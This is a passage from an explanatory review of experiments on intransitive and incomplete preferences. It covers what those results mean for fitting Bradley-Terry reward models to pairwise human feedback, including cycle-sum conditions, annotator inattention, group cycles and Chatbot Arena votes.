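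Each choice is reasonable given what she knows at the time, and she cycles only because she learns something different from each pair. If this explanation is right, the cycle should disappear once she knows the usual range of ratings. Kivetz and Simonson told participants the typical range of each attribute, so this explanation is unlikely to account for all of their results. But a range doesn't tell people how much an attribute should matter to them, so participants may still have inferred that from each pair.

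### Longer menus

Studies of longer menus have mostly measured whether people choose at all and how they feel afterwards. In the best-known study, Iyengar and Lepper (2000) set up a tasting table in a Californian supermarket with either 24 jams or six. The larger display attracted 60% of passing shoppers and the smaller one 40%. But only 3% of those who stopped at the larger display bought a jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one. In another experiment, people who chose a chocolate from 30 were less satisfied with it than people who chose from six.

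Offering more options doesn't consistently produce this effect, which researchers call choice overload. In a 2010 meta-analysis of 50 experiments, Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd found an average effect close to zero, with large differences between studies. In a 2015 meta-analysis of 99 results, Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman identified conditions that explain some of these differences. Overload was more likely when the options were hard to compare, the task was demanding, people were unsure what they wanted, or they intended to buy something rather than just browse.

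None of these outcomes is a preference cycle. A shopper could have a perfect ranking of all 24 jams and still walk away because she doesn't want to spend ten minutes tasting them. A shopper who buys a jam and regrets it hasn't necessarily contradicted any earlier preference.

A researcher who tests every pair is more likely to find a cycle somewhere in a longer list. Five options form 10 triples, 10 options form 120, and 24 options form 2,024. Mistakes therefore have far more chances to form a cycle, even if people make no more of them per comparison.

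### Noise, cycles or both

Sharp trade-offs can produce accidental cycles, but there is a limit to how many. Suppose someone truly ranks A above B above C, and picks the better option with probability p from A and B, q from B and C, and r from A and C. If her answers are independent, the chance that they form a cycle is

pq(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − q)r.

In Shubatt and Yang's model, r can't be lower than both p and q. A's advantage over C is the sum of its advantage over B and B's advantage over C, while the total of the differences between A and C is no larger than the other two totals combined. The ratio of advantage to total differences is therefore at least as high for A and C as for one of the other two pairs. If r equals p, the formula simplifies to p(1 − p), which is never more than 25%, and a higher r only reduces it. The same holds if r equals q, so however hard the comparisons are,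 this kind of noise produces no more cycles than the 25% expected from coin flips.

Cycle rates in some of the experiments are well above that limit. Butler and Pogrebna's most cyclic triple produced cycles 59.5% of the time. The participant who chose between job candidates with probabilities of 80%, 81% and 82% would produce a cycle about 54% of the time if the choices were independent. Complexity therefore seems to add both noise and systematic cycles. The noise comes from trade-offs that are hard to judge, and the cycles come from comparing options attribute by attribute or from treating the same gap in the facts differently from pair to pair.

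Noise is much more widespread than cycles. Enke and Shubatt found it across thousands of lottery problems that nobody had designed to produce cycles, whereas researchers deliberately built a circular pattern into the sets of holidays, bars and health clubs. Noise can also hide cycles. In the experiment with job candidates, 15 of the 21 participants significantly favoured whichever candidate was better on more attributes, but only ten had a significant cycle in that direction.

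The cycles in the bar experiments also involved options of equal value. When Tsetsos and colleagues made the bars in one stream about 5% taller, people usually chose that stream, even if it had the taller bar in fewer of the pairs. People's tendency to discount weaker values could change a close decision, but rarely made them choose a clearly worse option.

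## When people cannot or will not rank two options

In most of the experiments described so far, people had to pick an option even if they had no clear preference. There are at least three reasons why someone might not have one:

- Indifference: she considers the two options equally good.
- Incomparability: neither option is better for her, but they are not equally good either.
- Uncertainty: she prefers one of them, or would after more thought, but doesn't know which.

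Only incomparability violates the definition of comparability, but in all three cases she may hesitate and may answer differently when asked again.

### The small-improvement test

One way to tell incomparability from indifference is to make one option slightly better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives an example from Joseph Raz, in which a person could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist and thinks neither career is better. Suppose the law firm offers her an extra $1,000 a year. She prefers the better-paid legal career to the original one. If the original were exactly as good for her as the musical career, the better-paid one would be better than the musical career too. But she may well still think neither is better, which suggests that she wasn't indifferent to begin with.

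In *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang describes someone who tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie and finds neither tastier. Whipped cream makes the pie tastier to this person, but still not tastier than the sorbet. Chang argues that such options are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good.

Chang argues for a fourth relation, rather than no relation at all, by comparing Mozart's creativity with Michelangelo's. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable to the last sculptor. She thinks a small difference in one respect can't make two comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart must also be comparable to every earlier sculptor, including Michelangelo. The weak point is that many small steps can add up to a large change, as they do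 in the row of coffee cups.

Chang counts options that are on a par as comparable, but economists would not, because the person neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them. Wlodek Rabinowicz instead defines two options as on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one to the other. On this view, two careers can be on a par even if everyone who considers them has a definite preference.

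Other philosophers deny that the test reveals a fourth relation or a gap in the ranking. John Broome and others think "better than" is vague, as "bald" is. There may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald, and no fact about which of the three usual relations holds between the careers. Espinoza's *The small improvement argument* (2008) argues that the test can't distinguish this kind of vagueness from incomparability. Others think one career is better, or the two are equally good, and the person doesn't know which.

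Chang replies that people have authority over what tastes better to them at the moment, so ignorance can't explain the dessert case. She also argues against vagueness, because if there were no fact about what to choose, it would always be reasonable to choose arbitrarily, and hard choices would no longer be hard. This second argument is more convincing for careers than for desserts, since tossing a coin seems a reasonable way to choose between sorbet and pie.

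### Differences too small to notice

The small-improvement test also assumes that indifference is transitive, and the coffee drinker who can't taste a single grain of sugar shows that it may not be. In 1956, Luce described preferences like hers with what he called a semiorder. Each option has a score u, and a person prefers x to y only if

u(x) > u(y) + 1,

where 1 is the largest difference she fails to notice. Otherwise she is indifferent, unless y beats x by more than 1. Her strict preferences are transitive, because two gaps of more than 1 add up to more than 2. Her indifference is not, because two gaps of less than 1 can add up to more than 1.

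Suppose the original legal career scores 0, the musical career 0.8 and the better-paid legal career 1.5. She prefers the better-paid legal career to the original, but is indifferent between the musical career and either legal career. This pattern was supposed to reveal incomparability, but here every career has a score.

A second raise can rule this explanation out. If she prefers the legal career with both raises to the same career with only the first, its score with both must be above 2. The musical career can't score more than 1, or she would have preferred it to the original legal career. She should therefore prefer the legal career with both raises to the musical career. If she still has no preference between them, a semiorder can't explain her answers.

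### Letting people say "I don't know"

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, let people report indifference separately from not knowing their preference. Their main sample was 639 people online, who compared 25 gambles with each of two reference gambles. Each gamble paid one amount if a dictionary's word of the day three days later was a verb, and another amount if it wasn't. People could rank either gamble higher, rank both "exactly the same", or say they didn't know how they ranked them.

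The payment scheme gave people a reason to be honest about when they couldn't compare two gambles. Nielsen and Rigotti used each person's answers to estimate which of two other gambles she would prefer, and if she was selected for payment on this part, they paid her according to the estimate. They left out any comparison she said she couldn't make, so it couldn't distort the estimate.

About 39% of people said "I don't know" at least once, but they did so in only about 3% of all comparisons. People seem to have understood the difference between "I don't know" and "exactly the same". When they compared a gamble with itself, 93% said "exactly the same" and less than 1% said "I don't know". They also tended to say "I don't know" when the gambles had very different payoffs and "exactly the same" when the gambles were more similar.

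In a separate test with 200 people, Nielsen and Rigotti hid some of the payoffs or replaced them with algebraic expressions. The share who said "I don't know" at least once rose to 76%. When both gambles paid $14 in one case and different hidden amounts in the other case, 36% said they didn't know how they ranked the gambles, and 51% ranked them the same.

Not knowing the odds wasn't the main reason for these answers. In two further versions, Nielsen and Rigotti told people that the chance was one third or one half, and 37% still said at least once that they didn't know. This suggests that people were unsure how much risk they wanted to take, although it can't show whether they had a hidden preference or none.

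The same people also made every comparison with only two possible answers. Violations of transitivity made up 4.0% of these forced choices, compared with 1.7% of strict preferences when people had all four answers. Counting violations that involved indifference raised the 1.7% to 3.3%. Of the violations in forced choices, 29% involved a pair that the person had elsewhere called equal or impossible to rank. But 22% of the transitive sets of choices also included such a pair, so the lack of a clear preference probably explains only a modest part of the violations.

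Nielsen and Rigotti also found that people reversed 14% of their strict preferences when they had to choose, and 95% of people did so at least once. They interpret these reversals as a sign of incompleteness that people may not be aware of. The 95% figure is weak evidence for this, because each person stated about 45 strict preferences. If everyone had a 7% chance of reversing each one by mistake, about 96% would do it at least once. People reversed their choices most often on the questions where others said "I don't know", with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 for the two reference gambles. Incomplete preferences would produce this pattern, but so would difficult comparisons.

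### Paying to put off a choice

Someone who can't rank two products may prefer not to choose yet. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people choose more consistently when they can wait. In two laboratory experiments, participants saw all 26 menus of two or more headsets from a set of five. One group had to choose every time, while the other could answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the computer picked one menu for each person to choose from again, and one person in four won the headset they chose. A winner who had put off the choice lost £1 in the first experiment or 50p in the second, and changing an earlier choice cost more.

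About 35% of the 154 people in the analysis who could defer a choice did so at least once, and this group deferred on nearly half of their menus. In the first experiment, they may have been paying for information, because they could try the headphones before their final choice. But people deferred about as often in the second experiment, where they couldn't try the options first.

| | Forced to choose | Free to defer |
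|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 128 | 154 |
| No contradictory choices | 57% | 71% |
| Same, after correcting for the number and type of choices | 57% | 61% |
| No contradictory choices, most indecisive third | 47% | 78% |
| No contradictory choices, most decisive third | 70% | 72% |

In a typical contradiction, a person chooses headset A when B is available, then chooses B from another menu that also contains A. The 14-point gap was statistically significant only when Costa-Gomes and colleagues pooled the two experiments (p = 0.018). Much of the gap arises because people who defer make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves. The third row corrects for this by subtracting the share of random choosers who would be consistent on the same menus, which reduces the gap to about four points.

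The researchers used a personality questionnaire to identify indecisive people. Forcing this group to choose seems to have made them much less consistent, but it had almost no effect on decisive people. In a third experiment, with pairs of lotteries, the group that could defer was not significantly more consistent overall than the group that had to choose.

### Unsure ranges and deliberate randomizing

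Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015), in *On preference imprecision*, measured the range of cash amounts for which people are unsure whether they prefer the cash or a lottery. They asked 82 people to compare lotteries with amounts of cash that rose in steps of 50p, and analysed the answers of 79. For each amount, people said whether they were sure they preferred the lottery, sure they preferred the cash, or unsure. One lottery paid £35 with a 60% chance and £17 otherwise. Someone might be sure she prefers this lottery to £23 and sure she prefers £27 to the lottery, but unsure about amounts in between.

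On average, 87% of people reported a range of cash amounts at which they were unsure whether they preferred a given lottery or the cash. These ranges varied sensibly, with an average width of £1 for a lottery paying £18 or £14 and £6.55 for one paying £30 or £6 with the same odds. The ranges didn't systematically shrink with practice, and they were related to how much people's valuations varied when they priced the same lottery again. But people had no financial incentive to report their ranges accurately, because payment depended only on a separate line marking where they would switch from the lottery to cash.

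The 87% figure doesn't conflict with the 3% that Nielsen and Rigotti found. Each list of cash amounts included the amount at which the person was closest to indifference, so almost everyone faced some difficult comparisons. A person who was unsure about a small part of a long list could count towards the 87%.

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, the manuscript of an article published in 2017, examined whether people vary their answers on purpose. They asked 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, the same questions three times in a row, and told them in advance that they would. In one hard question, students chose between a lottery that paid 10 or 90 tokens with equal chances and one that paid 32, 45, 45 or 56 tokens, depending on the roll of a four-sided die. Each token was worth five cents. On this question, 45% of students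 changed their answer at least once across the three repetitions.

71% of students varied their answers to at least one of the seven questions, almost always when neither lottery was clearly better. The computer selected one answer at random from the main parts of the experiment to determine the payment, so varying answers was a way of randomizing between lotteries. In an earlier part, 29% of students paid a token at least once for a coin flip to choose for them. In a final questionnaire, most of those who had varied their answers said they had done so deliberately, often to hedge or diversify.

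A person can randomize even if her preferences are complete. Suppose she is torn between a cautious and a bold attitude to risk. Lottery A is worth $6 to her if she is cautious and $4 if she is bold, while B is worth $4 and $6 respectively. If she values each lottery by the lower of its two values, A and B are worth $4 each, but a coin flip between them is worth roughly $5 under either attitude. She should therefore prefer the coin flip, even though she can rank every lottery, including the coin flip. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, attribute the randomizing in their experiment to a mixture of indifference, hedging and incomplete preferences. They also found choices that even flexible models of complete preferences often couldn't explain.

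*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports that incompleteness and intransitivity can occur in the same data. Most theories of risky choice are poorly suited to such data because they relax only one of the two assumptions, completeness or transitivity.

### Choosing and pricing

People's answers can also depend on how researchers ask about a preference. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people often choose one bet but put a higher price on another. One pair was:

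| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | $3.94 |

Many people choose a safe bet over a long shot but ask for more money to sell the long shot. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 students put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The researchers argued that people set a price by starting from the prize and adjusting too little for the odds.

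Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but prices the safe bet at $3.80 and the long shot at $5. Her answers seem to form a cycle: she prefers the safe bet to the long shot, the long shot to $4.50 in cash, and $4.50 to the safe bet. But she has made only the first of these choices, and the other two are inferred from her prices. If she had to choose between $4.50 and the long shot, she might take the cash. Her choices would then be transitive, with the cash first, the safe bet second and the long shot last, and the apparent cycle would be due to her overpricing the long shot.

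In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested what causes preference reversals by adding choices between each bet and an amount of cash. They attributed only about 10% of the reversals to cyclic choices, and most of the rest to people overpricing the long shot.

Uncertainty about what a bet is worth may contribute to the overpricing. In *Imprecision as an account of the preference reversal phenomenon*, Butler and Loomes tested a model in which people's values for the bets are imprecise, and it predicted reversals in both directions. According to Cubitt and colleagues, Butler and Loomes found that people were unsure over a wider range of values for long shots than for safer bets. Someone who is unsure whether a long shot is worth $2 or $7 can name a high price without contradicting anything she is sure about. But Cubitt and colleagues found little evidence that imprecision explains several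 other well-known anomalies in risky choice, so it probably isn't a general explanation.

*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes a similar difference between choosing and matching, a task in which people fill in a missing value to make two options equally good. It interprets such differences as evidence that people have no clear preference between some options.

### What a forced choice records

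A forced choice doesn't show why someone lacks a clear preference, but asking about a slightly improved option sometimes can.

| Why she has no clear preference | Forced choice between the originals | After a small but noticeable improvement to one |
|---|---|---|
| She is indifferent, and her indifference is transitive | Either could win | She chooses the improved option |
| The difference is too small to notice | Either could win | She may still have no preference, but a second noticeable improvement settles it |
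| The options are incomparable | Either could win | She may still have no preference, even after a second improvement |
| She doesn't know what she prefers | Either could win, perhaps the one she would favour on reflection more often | She may still be unsure |

Forcing a choice can also create cycles. The person with two possible careers prefers the better-paid legal career to the original one, but has no preference between the musical career and either of them. If she has to choose between music and each legal career, and flips a coin each time, she has a 25% chance of picking the original legal career over music and music over the better-paid legal career. Her three choices will then form a cycle, although she has only one strict preference.

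A "tie" option prevents this if she uses it. But a single button, whether it is labeled "tie" or "no preference", doesn't record which of the reasons in the table led her to press it. An annotator comparing two chatbot answers might press it because they are equally good, because one is more accurate and the other clearer, or because she can't tell whether either is correct.

Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by offering separate answers, as Nielsen and Rigotti did, although "I don't know how I rank them" still covers both incomparability and uncertainty. Researchers can also let people choose more than one option. *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) reports an experiment in which 138 people could do this with 50 menus of consumer goods. Most people's choices nearly fit a consistent ranking with at least one tie, and typically more than three ties.

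Researchers also have to decide what a tie means. If they treat every tie as equality, both legal careers must be exactly as good as the musical one, and therefore exactly as good as each other, even though the person prefers the one that pays more.

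## What one score per option can and cannot represent

Developers can fit a Bradley-Terry model to almost any set of pairwise choices, including forced choices between options that people can't rank. But the fitted scores reproduce the choices only under a strict condition, which is easiest to state in log-odds. The log-odds of choosing x over y are ln(P(x,y) / P(y,x)), which is 0 for a 50-50 split, about 0.85 if people choose x 70% of the time, and about −0.85 if they choose x 30% of the time.

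### The cycle-sum condition

In a Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of choosing x over y equal r(x) − r(y). Around any cycle of comparisons, the scores cancel:

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0.

Xing (2026) proves the converse in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*. If the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle, and the comparisons connect all the options, then some set of scores reproduces the data exactly. One such set gives one option a score of zero and gives each other option the sum of the log-odds along any chain of comparisons from it to the zero-scored option. All chains give the same sum because the log-odds around every cycle sum to zero.

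Transitive choices can fail this condition. If people choose A over B, B over C and A over C, each 70% of the time, their choices satisfy even strong stochastic transitivity, but the log-odds around the cycle sum to 0.85 + 0.85 − 0.85 = 0.85 rather than 0.

The condition restricts choices only where comparisons form a cycle. If annotators compare A with B and B with C, but never A with C, a Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly whatever they choose. A preference dataset with only two answers to each prompt therefore can't reveal a violation among the answers to any one prompt.

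In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show that a Bradley-Terry model fits exactly if each winning answer in a dataset comes from one pool and each losing answer comes independently from another. An answer's score is then the log of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. Conversely, any choice probabilities that fit the model could have come from such a process. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the model may fit poorly when someone produces the winning answer by editing the losing one, because the two are then not independent.

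### A fit that reverses the ranking

When the condition fails, the fitted scores can put two options in the wrong order. In an example from Xing, A is better than B, B is better than C, and most people choose the better option in each pair. The log-odds are e for A over B, e for A over C, and 5e for B over C, where e is a small positive number.

For small log-odds, fitting a Bradley-Terry model is almost the same as choosing the scores whose differences come closest to the log-odds by least squares. Set C's score to zero and call the other scores a and b. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the best scores minimise

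(a − b − e)² + (a − e)² + (b − 5e)².

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2a − b = 2e and 2b − a = 4e, so a = 8e/3 and b = 10e/3. The model ranks B above A, although A wins both of its comparisons.

The reversal also occurs at larger values of e, such as e = 0.4, where the exact scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C.

| Comparison | Actual choices | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
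| A over B | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 88% | 75% |

When every pair appears equally often, a Bradley-Terry model ranks options by total wins. If annotators compare each pair 100 times, A wins about 120 comparisons and B wins about 128. The model therefore ranks B above A, even though A narrowly beats B, because B beats C by a large margin.

### The part that scores leave out

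We can split any set of log-odds into a scorable part, which the best-fitting scores reproduce, and a cyclic component, which is whatever remains. For Xing's example, the split is:

| Comparison | Log-odds | Scorable part | Cyclic component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | e | −2e/3 | 5e/3 |
| B over C | 5e | 10e/3 | 5e/3 |
| C over A | −e | −8e/3 | 5e/3 |

The cyclic component is the same on all three pairs and runs from A to B to C and back to A. It accounts for about 31% of the sum of the squared log-odds. This share was much smaller in the public votes on chatbots that Xing analysed, though larger than sampling noise would explain.

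A cyclic component doesn't require cyclic preferences, so the name is slightly misleading. The majority choices form a cycle only if this component outweighs the scorable part wherever the two conflict. In the example, it outweighs the scorable part for A and B, which is why the fitted scores rank that pair incorrectly. The scorable part is larger for C and A, so the majority choices remain transitive.

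This way of splitting the data comes from *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008), which further divides the cyclic component into local cycles among three options and larger loops. For example, if annotators compare four options in a ring but never compare opposite ones, any inconsistency involves all four options.

### The fit depends on which pairs people compare

If a Bradley-Terry model fits exactly, the choice of pairs affects only how precisely we can estimate the scores, but otherwise it affects the scores themselves, even with unlimited data. The table shows the scores for Xing's example when annotators compare different pairs. The last two rows assume that e is small.

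| Pairs compared | A | B | C | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | 6e | 5e | 0 | A |
| A–C and B–C | e | 5e | 0 | B |
| All three, equally often | 8e/3 | 10e/3 | 0 | B |
| All three, with A–B three times as often as each other pair | 22e/7 | 20e/7 | 0 | A |

The top two rows contain no cycle, so the scores fit each row perfectly, but the best option differs between the two fits. A developer with only one of these datasets would see no sign of a problem.

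Pukdee and colleagues prove a similar result without assuming small log-odds. The standard training objective finds the scores whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the real ones, weighting each pair by how often it appears. They checked this on two simulated sets of choices. The first fitted a Bradley-Terry model, and the second didn't but had the same best-fitting scores. As the number of comparisons grew to 131,072, the estimated scores approached those scores in both sets. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points for the first set but was still 6.6 points for the second.

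### Equal value or a hidden difference

Xing's explanation for unequal log-odds is that some differences are harder to notice than others. In this model, an option's value R is what an annotator would assign to it after considering everything relevant. The log-odds of choosing x over y are

η + β(R(x) − R(y)).

Here β measures how much attention the annotator pays to the relevant difference, and η is a tendency to favour one answer for some other reason, such as its position or format. Both can vary from pair to pair. The formula is based on the theory of rational inattention, in which people collect less information when it is harder to get, but Xing treats the formula as a simplified model that the theory does not strictly imply.

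In the three-option example, the values are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and η is zero. The attention multiplier is e when people compare A with B, e/2 for A with C, and 5e for B with C. People easily see that B is better than C but barely notice the larger difference between A and C.

If β is the same for every pair and η is zero, the cycle sums are zero and the fitted scores are proportional to the true values. The sums are also zero if β is constant and each answer has its own fixed bonus, perhaps for sounding confident. The model then fits perfectly, but the scores include the bonus. So even a perfect fit doesn't show that the scores measure what annotators would prefer after careful thought.

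A 50-50 split is ambiguous in the same way. Two answers to a medical question might be equally good, so R(x) − R(y) is zero. Or one might recommend a dangerous dose that annotators don't notice, so β is zero. A Bradley-Terry model gives the two answers equal scores in both cases.

Choices alone can't separate these explanations. Whatever values we assign to the options, some set of η terms makes them fit the data exactly. Even if we assume that η is always zero, any values that agree with the majority on every pair will fit, given suitable attention multipliers. The choices can then show which option is better, but not by how much.

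More labels help only if annotators notice at least something, meaning β is above zero. When β is small, the number of labels needed to find out which answer is better grows in proportion to 1/β². If annotators are a tenth as attentive, developers need about 100 times as many labels.

Xing suggests that response times could provide some of the missing information, and tested this on an existing dataset in which 25 people chose which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Their average response time fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The response time gave a little information about the size of the difference, while a single choice gave almost none. But large differences were also easy to see in this task, so it didn't test whether response times can distinguish a tie from a large difference that people overlook. Someone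 who misses a dangerous dose might take just as long as someone comparing two equally good answers.

### When transitive people form a cyclic group

Disagreement between people can also break the cycle-sum condition. In Condorcet's example, three voters each have a transitive ranking, but two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. Each majority has log-odds of ln 2, or 0.69, so the cycle sum is 2.08. The scorable part is zero on every pair, so a Bradley-Terry model gives all three options the same score and predicts 50-50 splits, although every pair has a two-thirds majority.

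Pooling can cause a violation even when every individual fits a Bradley-Terry model and the majority choices are transitive. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example with two equally large groups, whose scores for three answers are:

| Answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If annotators compare only A and B, they choose B about 50.2% of the time, so B gets the higher score. If they also compare both answers with C, they choose A over C 86% of the time but B over C only 63% of the time. A then wins more comparisons in total and scores higher than B, both in a Bradley-Terry model and in direct preference optimisation, even though neither group of annotators likes C best. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that the odds of choosing A over B don't depend on other options (independence of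 irrelevant alternatives), but the fitted scores can still change when C is added.

### How likely are group cycles?

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) examines how often majority choices form a cycle when every annotator has a strict ranking. It requires only that the answer the majority prefers in each pair have the higher score, which is a weaker condition than the Bradley-Terry model imposes. If there are no ties, such scores exist exactly when the majority choices contain no cycle.

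There are six ways to rank three answers. Liu and colleagues simulated random mixtures of the six and found that about 6% of them produced a cycle. They then proved that with at least three annotators, whose rankings are independent and equally likely to take any order, the probability of at least one cycle among n answers is at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. As the number of answers grows, a cycle somewhere becomes almost certain.

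With three annotators, 12 of the 216 combinations of rankings of three answers (5.6%) produce a majority cycle. Thirty answers can be split into ten separate groups of three, so the probability of a cycle in at least one group is 1 − 0.944¹⁰, or about 44%. With 300 answers, it is 99.7%. The true probabilities are higher because these figures exclude cycles among answers from different groups.

Completely random rankings are unrealistic, so Liu and colleagues extended the result to a model in which each answer has a positive weight and better answers have larger weights. An annotator picks a first choice using Luce's formula, then applies it to the remaining answers to pick a second, and so on. The result still holds if the weights stay within fixed limits, however many answers there are, but the constants depend on those limits and on the number of annotators.

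Under the weighted model, the probability that an annotator ranks x above y follows the Bradley-Terry formula. In a large enough population, the majority therefore prefers whichever answer has the higher weight, so there are no cycles unless weights are tied. The cycles in the theorem come from asking a small panel.

Suppose the weights of three answers are 4, 2 and 1. Three annotators produce a cycle about 2.5% of the time, but 101 annotators do so less than 0.1% of the time. Adding answers makes cycles likely again if the number of annotators stays fixed. The weights have a limited range, so many answers must have similar weights, and the annotators will often get their order wrong.

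The theorem shows that a fixed panel's majority choices will almost certainly contain a cycle if there are enough answers, but not that the preferences of the whole population are cyclic. Such cycles are a real concern when a language model can produce a practically unlimited number of answers, though one cycle among thousands of nearly equal answers may do little harm. The theorem's model also excludes populations like Condorcet's, in which groups with different tastes produce a cycle that more polling won't remove. How common such populations are is an empirical question.

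Another result in the same paper may matter more for training. Under the same assumptions, the probability that some answer beats every other by a majority falls towards zero as the number of answers, n, grows. With three annotators, it falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Optimising a language model against a reward model pushes it towards the highest-scoring answer, but most of the panel will usually prefer some other answer to that one. This result is also limited by its assumption of a fixed panel and weights within fixed limits.

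### What pairwise choices cannot reveal

Pairwise choice probabilities leave out a lot about a population, even when every one is known exactly. Each population in this table splits 50-50 on all three pairs.

| Population | Chosen from A, B and C together |
|---|---|
| Half rank A, B, C and half rank C, B, A | A 50%, C 50% |
| Half rank A, C, B and half rank B, C, A | A 50%, B 50% |
| Everyone's ranking is random | 33% each |

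A Bradley-Terry model gives all three options the same score in both populations. But a company that could sell only two of the options should choose A and C for the first population, and A and B for the second, so that everyone gets their favourite.

Pairwise comparisons can miss how the appeal of one option varies with the appeal of another. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that an answer's appeal equals its score plus random noise, and that this noise is independent of the noise for any other answer. Independence is unrealistic if people who like one long, cautious answer also tend to like another.

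In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) study a model that allows such correlations by treating the options' appeal as jointly normal. They prove that with three or more options, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations produce the same pairwise choice probabilities. In the simplest case, all options have the same average appeal, and every pair splits 50-50 whatever the correlations.

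Pairwise choices also can't show which types of annotator are present. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof by Qin and colleagues that identifying the mix of types requires rankings of at least three answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a related argument by Chidambaram and colleagues that pairwise labels can be insufficient when groups' preferences differ systematically, and that developers need richer feedback, such as preferences among three answers.

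Missing this information can be harmful when a minority feels strongly. In another example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, 90% of people slightly prefer B to A, scoring B at 1 and A at 0.5. The other 10% find B offensive and score it at −10, with A at 0.5. About 56% of labels favour B, although its average score is −0.1 and A's is 0.5. The same share of labels would favour B if everyone preferred it by 0.24.

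### What larger menus add

Asking people to choose the best of three options fills in much of what is missing. Everyone who chooses B over C either likes B best of the three or ranks them A, B, C. The share with that ranking is therefore

P(B over C) − P(B from A, B and C).

For the first population in the table above, this gives 50% − 0% = 50%, the correct share. Repeating the calculation for the other five rankings gives their shares. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that in their model, best-of-three choices determine all the averages and correlations except for the zero point and scale, which no choices can determine.

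The researchers applied the model to data on sushi, films and jokes. Sea urchin was divisive, and people who liked it tended not to like tuna. For a two-item menu, the model without correlations selected two kinds of tuna, while the model with correlations selected tuna and sea urchin. Using a person's ranking of four options to predict their choice between two others raised accuracy from 66% to 68% among people who had ranked every sushi on a list, with practically no gain for films and jokes. In simulated data where all options had the same average appeal but their appeal was correlated, accuracy rose from 50% to 67%. Correlations improve predictions less when some options are more popular than others.

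All of this assumes that adding an option to the menu doesn't change how people rank the others, but context effects show that it often does. In Butler and Pogrebna's most cyclic triple of lotteries, Y's share rose from 35.5% against Z to 48.5% among all three, so the formula implies that −13% of people ranked the lotteries in the order X, Y, Z. An impossible result like this is still useful because it shows that no fixed mixture of rankings fits the data, which pairwise choices alone could not have revealed.

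### Repeated questions and a "no preference" option

Developers can also learn more from pairwise comparisons by changing how they ask. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that when anonymous forced choices split evenly, it's impossible to tell from the choices alone whether everyone wavers, people are divided into two stable camps, or nobody has a preference and they all pick at random.

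| Explanation for a 50-50 split | Two different annotators disagree | One annotator changes her answer | Annotators choose "no preference" if they can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two stable camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

To tell all three cases apart, developers need to ask each annotator the same question twice and offer a "no preference" option. Repeating the question identifies groups with stable but opposing preferences, and the extra option identifies people who have no preference. Using repeated answers this way assumes that an annotator's stable preference is the only thing linking them. If she remembers her first answer and repeats it, her wavering will look like a firm opinion.

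Neither change would distinguish equally good answers from answers whose difference annotators missed. Annotators who overlook a dangerous dose may sincerely report no preference, and they can overlook it just as easily when they rank three answers. Xing proposes experiments to test whether more time, better access to information or help from an AI system would let them notice it.

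## Tests on public votes between AI models

Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare AI models, has collected enough votes to test the cycle-sum condition on real preferences. The votes violate the condition only slightly, and the clearest violations are among closely related models.

### How Chatbot Arena works

On Arena, a visitor types any prompt and sees answers from two models side by side. She can vote for either answer, call a tie or press "both are bad", and she learns the models' names only after voting. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report in *Chatbot Arena* that the site collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people between April 2023 and January 2024. They rank the models by Bradley-Terry score.

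About a third of votes don't pick a winner. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found that 18.7% of about 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad".

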